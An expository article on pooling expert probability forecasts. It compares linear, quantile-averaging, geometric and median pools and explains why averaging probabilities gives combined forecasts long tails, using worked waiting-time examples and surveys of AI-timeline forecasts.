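# Pooling experts who disagree: why the combined forecast has an extreme tail, and how to decide with it

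## Turning several experts' forecasts into one distribution

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A health ministry that has to plan on one figure needs a rule for combining the three estimates. Averaging gives 50%, while taking the middle value gives 60%. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) traces simple averaging to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. The classic review is Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986).

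The choice of pooling rule matters more when experts forecast a quantity, such as the year in which something happens. Each expert then gives a probability distribution over the possible values, and the rules can assign very different probabilities to the extreme ones.

### What an expert distribution is

An expert distribution is one expert's full set of probabilities for an uncertain quantity. It is usually written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. If the quantity is the date of an event, the CDF at 2040 is the probability that the event has happened by 2040. The CDF rises from 0 towards 1 over time and never falls. Its slope is the density, which is high around the dates the expert thinks most likely.

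The same curve can be read from a probability back to a date. That date is a quantile (or percentile), the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 50% quantile is the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular survey of specialists. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the experts' typical quantiles for its arrival were 2039 at 25%, 2050 at 50% and 2065 at 75%.

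The tail is the part of a distribution far from its centre. For arrival dates, the tail that matters is mostly the late one, because an event can't happen before now but can take centuries.

### From a few answers to a curve

Because nobody can write down a probability for every year, researchers ask each expert for a few points, fit a curve through or near them, and combine the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) did this with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each respondent to a question about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The paper then fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family of curves that suits waiting times, to each person's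 answers and took the mean of the fitted curves.

Other teams choose different points and curves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the outer quarter on each side comes entirely from the curve the analyst picks. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, on the survival of pancreatic cancer patients, tried eight families of curve on each expert's answers and kept the one that fitted most closely. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study in health economics, had three answers per expert and a two-parameter curve, so it fitted one curve to the lower and middle answers and another to the middle and upper ones, then averaged the two.

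All of this adds beliefs that the expert never stated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey by Grace and colleagues and pointed out that a gamma curve, which has two parameters, cannot in general pass through three points. One respondent had put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

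However, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass exactly through all three points. Changing the rule for combining the curves affected it a good deal.

### Three experts and a waiting time

Suppose a decision maker trusts three experts equally, and each uses an exponential distribution to forecast how many years will pass before some event. The exponential is the simplest distribution for a waiting time. It assumes only a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of the event happening in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet, never changes. An expert with a mean wait of 20 years gives the event about a 5% chance of happening in the coming year. If 30 years pass without the event, that expert still gives it about a 5% chance in the following year and still expects to wait another 20 years. Radioactive atoms behave this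 way and new technologies probably do not, but the exponential makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

If the mean wait is m years, the CDF is

F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m)

and the quantile at probability p is −m × ln(1 − p). The median is therefore about 0.69 times the mean, and the 90% quantile about 2.30 times the mean. The median falls short of the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. The three experts have means of 5, 20 and 200 years.

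| Expert | Chance of the event in the coming year | Median wait | 90% quantile | Chance of waiting more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5 years | 18% | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 2 in a billion |
| Mean 20 years | 4.9% | 13.9 years | 46 years | 0.7% |
| Mean 200 years | 0.5% | 139 years | 461 years | 61% |

By the time the 5-year expert is 90% sure the event has happened, the 20-year expert gives it less than even odds. The gap between the 20-year and 200-year experts is even wider.

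### Four ways to combine them

The three CDFs all start at zero when plotted with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The 5-year expert's curve rises steeply almost at once, the 20-year expert's climbs more gently, and the 200-year expert's is still low at the right-hand edge of an ordinary page.

Now draw an upright line at year 10. It crosses the curves at heights of 86%, 39% and 5%. The average of those heights, 44%, is the combined probability that the event happens within ten years. Doing this at every year produces the linear pool, also known as the linear opinion pool, the mixture, or vertical averaging:

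F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₃(x)] / 3

The linear pool is called a "mixture" because it is the distribution of dates you get by choosing one of the experts at random and then drawing a date from that expert's distribution.

A level line works differently. Drawn at a height of 50%, it crosses the curves at the three medians, 3.5, 13.9 and 139 years, and the average of those, 52 years, is the median of the combined forecast. Repeating this at every height produces quantile averaging, or horizontal averaging, which some fields call the Vincent average. With Q(p) for the value at probability p, the formula is

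Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + Q₃(p)] / 3

Taylor and Meng (2023) note in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that no expert's CDF may have a flat stretch, because a horizontal line at that height would meet it at many values.

The geometric pool averages on a logarithmic scale, which is why many authors call it the logarithmic pool. For a quantity such as a date, it multiplies the experts' densities at each value, takes the cube root (with three experts) and rescales the result:

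f(x) = c × [f₁(x) × f₂(x) × f₃(x)]^(1/3)

Here f is a density, and c is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. For a yes/no event, the same method amounts to taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three epidemiologists' odds on eradicating polio are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.96, which is a probability of 49%.

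An analyst can therefore apply the idea to a date either by pooling the densities or by treating "has it happened yet?" as a yes/no question for each year and pooling the odds. The two methods give different answers. For the three waiting times, pooling the densities gives a 57% probability by year 10, and pooling the odds gives 37%. Below, "geometric pool" for a date means the pool of densities.

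Last, the median pool takes the middle probability at each value:

F(x) = the median of F₁(x), F₂(x) and F₃(x)

With an odd number of experts, taking the median height on each vertical line gives the same curve as taking the median year on each horizontal line, a result that Taylor and Meng credit to Hora and colleagues (2013). In the example, the three curves never cross after year zero, so the median pool is the 20-year expert's forecast.

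All four formulas treat the experts alike. Each rule also has a weighted version, in which someone with a better record counts for more.

Different pooling methods can give very different results even when the forecasts are just two bell curves. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) combines two forecasts of the number of cases of a disease, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool has two humps, one at each centre. The quantile average is a single bell centred on 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The geometric pool works out as a single bell centred on 116, close to the narrower forecast, with a standard deviation of 6.3.

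### Doubt and disagreement

A combined forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues call these within-forecaster uncertainty and between-forecaster disagreement. Across all the questions on which their panel of AI specialists could express uncertainty, within-forecaster uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and between-forecaster disagreement for 51%.

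The linear pool can look the same whether the experts are all very unsure or disagree with each other. Suppose two equally weighted experts both think an event is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2060. Their linear pool is flat over those thirty years. The pool would be identical if one expert were certain the event would fall between 2030 and 2045, the other were certain it would fall between 2045 and 2060, and each thought all dates within their own period equally likely. In that case at least one expert must be wrong, but the pool doesn't show it.

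Surveys often draw a narrow band around the combined curve. This band shows how precisely the sample estimates the average answer, so it shrinks as more people reply, whether or not they agree. Grace and colleagues warn that their own band narrowed between two surveys because the sample had grown, not because opinions had converged. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, which shows the spread of opinion.

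### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from different evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two political analysts, one living in Russia and the other in the United States, who both follow their local news. Each knows things the other does not, and their forecasts would probably move closer together if they shared what they had read. Dietrich and List argue that forecasts based on private information should be combined by a different rule from forecasts based on information everybody shares.

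People with the same facts can still disagree about how those facts lead to an outcome. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave economists and other groups the same three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and asked how each would affect growth and employment. The economists' forecasts under the fastest scenario were more spread out than their ordinary forecasts. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would exist, so sharing news would not settle it.

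Experts' forecasts can also differ because they understood the question differently. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events seem nearly identical, but the combined forecast reached 50% 69 years later for occupations. The team could not establish why. They consider several explanations, including that the word "occupations" made some respondents think of physical work that they had otherwise overlooked, and that some answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to prevent such misunderstandings with a definition that specifies how good the system must be, at what share of the tasks in which jobs, and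 at what cost.

If two experts answer a question with different events in mind, the average of their answers is a forecast of neither event, and the question needs to be reworded and asked again. Nobody could tell from the three curves alone whether the 5-year, 20-year and 200-year experts have read different evidence, hold different models or have different events in mind.

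## Why an average of forecasts has such a long tail

In the linear pool, the chance of waiting longer than x years is the average of the chances the experts give. At 100 years, the three experts give chances of 2 in a billion, 0.7% and 61%, which average 20%. Almost all of that comes from the 200-year expert. If the other two became even surer of an early date, the average would barely fall, because their chances are already close to zero.

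Write S(x) for the probability that the event has not happened by year x, which is 1 − F(x). For the three experts,

S(x) = [e^(−x/5) + e^(−x/20) + e^(−x/200)] / 3

The terms for the 5-year and 20-year experts shrink so quickly that beyond a century S(x) is very nearly e^(−x/200) / 3, a third of the 200-year expert's own chance of a longer wait. The pooled chance therefore falls to 10% when that expert's chance is 30%, at 200 × ln(1/0.3) = 241 years, and to 1% when that expert's is 3%, at 701 years. So the pooled 90% and 99% quantiles are this expert's 70% and 97% quantiles.

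A lone dissenter in a larger group has the same effect further out in the tail. Suppose nine experts hold the 20-year forecast and one holds the 200-year forecast. Adding the dissenter moves the linear pool's median from 14 years to 16 and its 90% quantile from 46 to 69, but it moves the 99% quantile from 92 years to 461.

### The example under all four rules

The table gives the combined wait in years, with the three experts weighted equally.

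| Rule | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 13.8 | 241 | 701 | 75 |
| Quantile averaging | 52 | 173 | 345 | 75 |
| Geometric pool | 8.2 | 27 | 54 | 11.8 |
| Median pool | 13.9 | 46 | 92 | 20 |

The linear pool's median has no simple formula, so we find it by trial and error. It is about 13.8 years, because the three experts put the chance of a longer wait than that at 6%, 50% and 93%, which average about 50%.

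Quantile averaging is simpler. Each expert's quantile is proportional to that expert's mean wait, so the average of the three at probability p is −75 × ln(1 − p). This is the quantile function of an exponential distribution with a mean of 75 years.

The geometric pool is also exponential. Multiplying exponential densities adds their hazard rates, and the cube root divides the sum by three. The experts' mean waits of 5, 20 and 200 years give rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 a year, so the pooled rate is 0.085 and the mean wait is 1/0.085 = 11.8 years. The 5-year expert has the most influence because 0.2 is much larger than the other two rates. Quantile averaging uses the mean waits instead, which gives the 200-year expert the most influence.

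The linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean. The linear pool is a mixture, so its mean is the average of the experts' means. Quantile averaging gives the same result because a distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all probability levels, and the order of averaging across experts and levels doesn't matter. In the example, both means are 75 years. Quantile averaging gives the later date at every level below about 83%, where both methods give roughly 131 years, and the linear pool gives the later date at every level above that.

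The linear pool's median is about a quarter of the quantile average's, but its 99% quantile is twice as late. So a planner who cares about the typical case and one who cares about the worst delays would rank the two rules in opposite orders.

### Spread within experts and between them

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For the linear pool, the variance splits exactly into two parts. Let expert i have mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let M be the average of the means. Drawing an expert at random and then a date, the average squared date is the average of vᵢ + mᵢ². Subtracting M² leaves

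pooled variance = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − M)²

This is the law of total variance. The average of the vᵢ is the within-forecaster variance, and the variance of the means is the between-forecaster variance. An exponential distribution's variance is its mean squared, so the three experts' variances are 25, 400 and 40,000, which average 13,475. Their means lie 70, 55 and 125 years from the combined mean of 75, and the average squared distance is 7,850. The total variance is 21,325, which gives a standard deviation of 146 years.

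Disagreement accounts for 37% of that total. The 200-year expert's own uncertainty contributes 13,333 of the remaining 13,475. The long tail in this example therefore comes more from one very unsure expert than from the distance between the experts' means. The relative size of the two parts varies a good deal between surveys.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proved that the variance of a quantile average is never larger than the average of the experts' variances. In the example, the quantile average has a variance of 5,625, which is a standard deviation of 75 years. The distance between the experts' forecasts does not affect its variance. For Howerton and colleagues' two bell curves of disease cases, the standard deviation is 12.7 for the linear pool and 7.5 for the quantile average. Moving the centre of the higher forecast from 120 to 1,000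 raises the linear pool's standard deviation to about 450 but does not change the quantile average's.

Whether the disagreement term belongs in the forecast depends on how accurate the experts' stated variances are. Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, use the identity that the experts' average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the disagreement among them. Suppose each expert's stated variance matches that expert's squared error on average. The average forecast then has an expected squared error equal to the average variance minus the expected disagreement, but the linear pool's variance is the average variance plus the disagreement. The pool's variance is therefore too large, on average, by twice the expected disagreement.

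If the three waiting-time forecasts were typical of a long series, the variance that fits the errors would be 13,475 − 7,850 = 5,625, a standard deviation of 75 years instead of the linear pool's 146. Quantile averaging gives the same figure here only because an exponential's standard deviation equals its mean. Knüppel and Krüger's result implies that a linear pool of well-calibrated experts is too spread out, though they add that the extra width can help when experts' own variances are too small. The result is about variance, so it does not show how much probability belongs in the far tail.

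### Each quiet year makes the pooled forecast slower

Every expert in the example has a constant hazard rate. The linear pool does not. Its hazard rate starts at the average of the three rates, 8.5% a year, and falls towards 0.5%, the lowest of the three. (These are instantaneous rates. A rate of 20% a year gives an 18% chance over a full year, because the chance of the event's still being ahead shrinks as the year goes on.)

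An uneventful stretch is evidence about which expert is right. Suppose each of the three starts with a one-third chance of being right. The 5-year expert put the chance of 50 quiet years at about 1 in 22,000, the 20-year expert at 8% and the 200-year expert at 78%. After 50 quiet years, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the matching chance and rescales, which leaves the 200-year expert with 78/86 of the weight, or about 90%.

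| Years without the event | Pooled chance of getting this far without it | Weight on the 200-year expert | Pooled hazard rate, per year | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 8.5% | 75 years |
| 10 | 56% | 56% | 3.7% | 120 years |
| 20 | 43% | 70% | 2.1% | 146 years |
| 50 | 29% | 90% | 0.9% | 183 years |
| 100 | 20% | 99% | 0.55% | 198 years |

The expected further wait more than doubles in the first half-century, although no expert has changed their forecast. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains why a longer past can imply a longer future even for things that never become sturdier. Ord's example is a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life. Each hour without a decay makes a slow decay rate more likely, so the observer's estimate of the remaining wait grows even though the isotope has not changed. The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to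 uncertain discount rates.

The geometric pool in the example also begins at 8.5% a year and stays there. It gives 50 quiet years only a 1.4% chance, and if they happen anyway, the average remaining wait is still 11.8 years. Anyone who keeps using a linear pool after making it is committed to believing the slow expert more with each quiet year, whereas a geometric pool keeps the experts' weights fixed unless the user changes them.

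Experts forecasting a technology may well think the hazard is rising as progress accumulates, but the pooled hazard can still fall. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, describe a batch of miniature light bulbs of uneven quality whose failure rate rose at first and later fell, because the weakest bulbs burned out first and left the sturdier ones. The fall need not last. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) mixes a constant hazard with a rising one, and the combined hazard first drops and eventually climbs. If the experts whose forecasts still carry weight after a long wait think the event is becoming more likely, the pooled hazard will eventually rise too.

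### How thin tails can add up to a power law

An average of three forecasts can't have a heavier tail than the heaviest-tailed of the three. Past the first few years, S(x) lies between e^(−x/200) / 3 and e^(−x/200), so the pool's tail shrinks at the same rate as the 200-year expert's. Its upper quantiles are about 220 years (200 × ln 3) below that expert's, and each tenfold cut in the remaining probability adds 461 years to the quantile.

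With a continuous range of possible hazard rates, the tail can be of a different kind. Suppose the hazard rate λ is itself uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, with scale b and shape c:

g(λ) = λ^(c−1) × e^(−λ/b) / (b^c × Γ(c))

Γ(c) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For a known λ, the chance of no event by year t is e^(−λt). Averaging over λ means integrating e^(−λt) × g(λ) over all positive rates. The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(t + 1/b)), so the integrand is another gamma curve with 1/b replaced by t + 1/b. Its integral is known from the constant in g, and the result is

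S(t) = (1 + bt)^(−c)

This is the Lomax distribution, a form of the Pareto distribution. Its tail follows a power law, so at large t, doubling the wait divides the remaining probability by about 2^c. An exponential tail eventually falls much faster, because it shrinks by a fixed factor with each additional year. The Lomax hazard rate is bc / (1 + bt). It starts at the average rate bc and declines towards zero, because there is no slowest expert whose rate would set a floor.

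The three rates in the example average 8.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 8.3%. A gamma distribution with shape 1 and scale 0.085 fits them well, since its average and standard deviation are both 8.5%. It gives S(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.085t).

| Quantile | Linear pool of the three experts | Gamma-distributed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.8 years | 11.8 years |
| 90% | 241 years | 106 years |
| 99% | 701 years | 1,165 years |
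| 99.9% | 1,162 years | 11,753 years |

The gamma version gives a shorter wait at 90% but one ten times as long at 99.9%. Its mean wait is infinite, as it is for any gamma shape of 1 or less. The two descriptions of expert opinion therefore give very different far tails and mean waits, despite having almost the same average rate and the same spread of rates.

They differ in the probability they give to hazard rates close to zero. Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that when the possible rates run down to zero, the combined hazard's late behaviour depends only on how the probability is distributed near zero. If the density there is finite and positive, the hazard eventually falls as 1/t. Ord gets the same power law from a rate that is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum. He also shows that if the rate certainly exceeds some fixed positive number, the tail eventually becomes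 exponential. In his model, the tail still follows a power law if the hazard grows as a power of time and its scale is uncertain, but not if the hazard grows exponentially.

If low rates are rare enough, the pooled tail shrinks faster than a power law. *Spatial hierarchical modeling of threshold exceedances using rate mixtures* (2019) covers such intermediate cases. If experts' mean waits followed an exponential distribution, the pooled tail would shrink roughly as e^(−c√t), where c is a positive constant, which is slower than any single expert's tail but faster than any power law.

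Averaging bell curves can produce a long tail, as averaging waiting times does. If the centre is known but the variance is uncertain, and one over the variance follows a gamma distribution, the average is a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails on both sides. A normal value lands more than five standard deviations above its centre about once in 3.5 million draws. A value from a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a very uncertain variance, lands more than five scale units above its centre about once in 130 draws.

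Real panels are finite, so the tail of their linear pool is no heavier than that of the slowest-decaying forecast in it. But *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (2026) cites a theorem that sums of exponentials can approximate a broad class of smoothly falling curves, including the Lomax curve, as closely as one likes. The pooled forecast of a few hundred experts with widely scattered rates can look like a power law for centuries before the slowest-decaying forecast dominates.

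### Tails that no expert forecast

The explanation so far takes the experts' curves at face value, but a pooled tail may come largely from how the analyst extended those curves beyond the few answers the experts gave.

Suppose a survey asks the 200-year expert for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the answers are 58, 139 and 277 years. The expert puts a quarter of their probability beyond 277 years, which is one-twelfth of the pool's probability. The expert's answers therefore support the pooled forecast only up to its 92% point. The pool's 99% quantile of 701 years comes from the shape of the curve assumed for the expert beyond 277 years.

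The shape of the curve can greatly change the far tail of the pooled forecast. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years) with the same median and 75% quantile as the exponential puts the 25% quantile at 69 years instead of 58, a mismatch that a fitting procedure might well accept. Switching to the lognormal hardly changes the pooled 90% quantile, which goes from 241 years to 238. But the pooled 99% quantile rises from 701 years to about 960, and the 99.9% quantile doubles, from 1,162 to about 2,330. This fits Adamczewski's finding that the choice of curve barely moved the combined AI forecast, because the dates he compared stop at the 80% point.

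The gap between the answers and the fitted curve is widest when a survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities. Adamczewski reports that in the half of that AI survey which did so, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automated within 50 years, the longest horizon in the question. The fitted curve determined how the remaining 90% was spread over later years.

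The choice of curve family can restrict what kind of tail a forecast has. A gamma curve, the kind used for the AI survey, always has an exponential tail. In the generalised Pareto distribution, common in the study of extreme events, the tail depends on the sign of the shape parameter. A positive value gives a power law, zero gives an exponential, and a negative value gives a latest possible date for the event.

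The exponential curve can also make a tail too thin. It gives the 5-year expert a 2-in-a-billion chance of a wait beyond 100 years, a number that no survey asked for and few people could defend. Raising it to 1% moves the linear pool's chance of waiting more than a century only from 20.4% to 20.8%, but if the three experts' odds are pooled instead (the geometric pool), the chance rises from 0.03% to 4.5%. An analyst therefore has to worry about experts with invented fat tails when using the linear pool, and about those with invented thin tails when using the geometric pool.

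A few respondents to the AI survey gave enormous numbers of years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, and the median answer was 70. If the slow expert in the example had a mean wait of 200,000 years instead of 200, the linear pool's median would rise only from 13.8 to 15.7 years, while the quantile average's median would rise from 52 to about 46,000 years. The linear pool's 90% quantile would also jump, to roughly 241,000 years.

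**A chance of "never".** A curve fitted to an expert's forecast dates eventually reaches 100%, so it assumes that the event will happen. An expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that it never will can't express this by naming years, and the curve spreads the 30% over very late dates. Ord notes that if the hazard rate falls quickly enough, the event may never happen, and the distribution must then include infinity as a possible value.

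The pooling rules give very different results when experts can answer "never". Suppose the 200-year expert gives "never" a 30% chance and the other two give it none. The linear pool then has a 10% chance of "never", so it has no finite 99% quantile. Quantile averaging has a 30% chance, because above the 70% level one of the three dates is infinite, which makes the average infinite. The geometric pool has no chance of "never", because two of the three experts gave it zero, which makes the product zero. Asking separately whether the event will ever happen avoids confusing "never" with "in the year 2700". The Forecasting Research Institute's arrival dates similarly separate the two by assuming arrival before 2100.

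Cooke points out a practical advantage of quantile averaging: if every expert gives dates for the same percentiles, an analyst can average the dates at each percentile without fitting curves. The linear pool needs every expert's probability at the same date, which experts don't supply when they name different dates for their 50% point. It therefore requires fitted curves even in the middle of the distribution, though they distort the tail most. An analyst can check for this distortion by refitting the few experts who gave the latest dates with heavier-tailed and lighter-tailed curves and seeing which pooled quantiles move.

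## The case for averaging probabilities

Defenders of the linear pool argue that its long tail is the correct thing to believe if one of the experts has the right model and nobody knows which one.

### One of the experts is right

The argument rests on the law of total probability, by which the chance of an outcome is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading and 80% on the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance of being true is 55%, the plain average.

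If each of the three waiting-time experts has a one-third chance of having the right model, the chance of waiting more than a century is 20%, as in the linear pool. Someone who accepts that premise can't put the chance at 1%, because the one-third chance that the 200-year expert is right alone makes it at least 20%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that defends averaging as a rule of thumb, starts from a strong premise. It assumes that one expert uses all the available information and gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. It also assumes that the other experts' forecasts add nothing, and that you can't tell who the good expert is even after seeing all the numbers.

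The essay concedes that averaging fails when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a proposition starts at 50%, and two experts each gather independent evidence that lowers their forecast to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the proposition. Together that makes 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%, but the average is 25%.

The premise therefore suits people who share the same facts but hold rival models, like many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed about AI. It doesn't suit the two political analysts, because they follow different local news. It also assumes that one of the experts has the right model, but all three waiting-time experts could be wrong.

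### Merging outcomes

Averaging also keeps a forecast consistent however the analyst groups the outcomes. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging gives every event a third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. A reader suggested rescaling them to add up to 100%. Someone else replied that the first event's probability would then be 32.5% if the experts were asked about it alone and 33.3% if they were asked about all three.

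A pooling rule satisfies marginalisation if merging outcomes and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling and then merging. Unlike the geometric pool, the linear pool has this property. The table shows the pooled chance that the event the three experts are forecasting happens within ten years, under three ways of dividing the future into outcomes.

| Periods that the analyst pools | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
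|---|---|---|
| Before year 10, after year 10 | 44% | 37% |
| Before year 10, years 10 to 100, after year 100 | 44% | 46% |
| Every instant separately | 44% | 57% |

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, weighted averages, or linear pools, are the only pooling rules that meet two conditions. As Dietrich and List present the theorem, the pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if all the experts agree, the pool must match their shared probabilities. McConway showed that the first condition is equivalent to marginalisation.

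The core of the proof is short. Let D be the rule that turns a list of the experts' probabilities for an event into a pooled probability. (An earlier step shows that D must be the same for every event.) Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and let x and y be the experts' lists for A and B. Each expert's probability for "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities for the two events. The pooled probabilities must add up in the same way:

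D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

A function that adds up like this and is never negative must be a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the condition about agreement makes the weights total 1. With two outcomes, the pooled chances of A and not-A only have to total 100%. Pooling the odds also achieves that, so the trouble with odds doesn't show up in a single yes/no question.

The theorem also rules out giving an expert different weights for different events. An analyst who trusts one expert about the next decade and another about the next century can't weight the first more heavily for early dates and the second more heavily for late ones, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to one.

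Dietrich and List doubt the first condition. They see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities experts give that combination, and not also on those they give snow and wind separately. They conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions, but not as the best use of the group's information.

### Bets and distances

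Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and you trust them equally. The average of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $10 if the first expert is right and $1 if the second is, so it is worth $5.50 to you. If you relied on the 3.2% figure, you would be willing to sell these tickets for $4 and would lose an average of $1.50 on each.

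*Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same reasoning to a single person who would bet on an event at 1% and against it at 10%, but would refuse to bet at anything in between. According to the essay, the gap exists because another person's willingness to bet suggests that they know something. To settle on one figure, the bettor should average the probabilities they might hold after learning what the other person knows, weighting each by how likely they are to end up holding it. Like the ticket argument, this one assumes that exactly one of the candidate probabilities will turn out to be the right one to hold.

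A different argument needs no such assumption. It treats pooling as a search for the distribution that is closest, on average, to the experts' distributions. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures closeness with scoring rules, which penalize a forecast according to the outcome. The distance between two distributions is the extra penalty you should expect for stating one when the other is true. Krüger proved that the linear pool minimizes the average distance for a large family of scoring rules called kernel scores.

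Under the continuous ranked probability score, a common kernel score for quantities such as dates, the distance between two forecasts is the squared gap between their CDFs, added up over all dates. At each date, the mean of the experts' probabilities has the smallest average squared gap to them. The linear pool takes this mean at every date, so it has the smallest average distance to the experts' forecasts.

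Krüger also shows that under any kernel score the linear pool's penalty is smaller than the experts' average penalty by an amount that depends only on how far apart their forecasts are. Suppose two experts forecast 30% and 80%, and the penalty is the squared error. If the event happens, the experts' penalties average 0.265 and the pool's is 0.2025. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.365 and 0.3025. The gain is 0.0625 either way. The pool is therefore guaranteed to beat the average expert, but not the best expert or another pooling rule.

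Which distribution is closest to the experts' forecasts also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, is not a kernel score, and its distance between two distributions can depend on the direction in which it is measured. The closest distribution is the geometric pool in one direction and the linear pool in the other.

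### Too much spread

The best-known formal objection is that the average of good forecasts is too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, as long as at least two of them carry weight. Suppose an event has a 50% prior probability, and two calibrated forecasters see independent clues and each say either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, the average is also 80%, but the two clues together make the event 94% likely.

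*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to full distributions. The proof uses the percentile at which the outcome falls in each forecast. If an expert is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The linear pool's CDF is the average of the experts' CDFs, so the outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' forecasts. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, unless those numbers always move together. The outcomes therefore bunch around the middle of the pooled distribution, which means it is too wide.

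Suppose a project's cost overrun is the sum of two independent parts, each a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. One expert knows the first part and the other knows the second. Each forecasts a bell curve centred on the part they know, with a standard deviation of 1, and each is calibrated. The outcome lands within the middle 90% of the linear pool's distribution 99% of the time. (Someone who knew what both experts know would know the overrun exactly.)

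The problem gets worse as the experts differ more. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that diversity is usually the reason for combining forecasts. Knüppel and Krüger showed that the excess variance is twice the expected disagreement, and Krüger shows that this result carries over to every kernel score.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct the pooled CDF by passing it through a second curve, which an analyst fits to past forecasts so that outcomes again fall evenly across the pooled forecast's percentiles. This correction worked for forecasts of daily temperatures and stock returns, but an analyst can't fit the curve for an event that happens only once.

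The main reply is that real experts are often overconfident, and the extra spread helps correct for this. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves suggest that this helps explain why linear pooling has done well in practice. Suppose the two cost experts have the same information as before, but each states a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The outcome then lands within the middle 90% of each expert's distribution only 59% of the time, but within the middle 90% of the pooled distribution about 88% of the time.

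The near-perfect correction in this example is luck, because the size of the experts' disagreement needn't match the size of their overconfidence. If the two experts gave the same overconfident forecast, the linear pool would be just as overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, warns that a pool of overconfident experts who differ little may remain overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, conclude that the linear pool's width is useful when individual forecasts are too narrow, and that quantile averaging is better when they are too wide.

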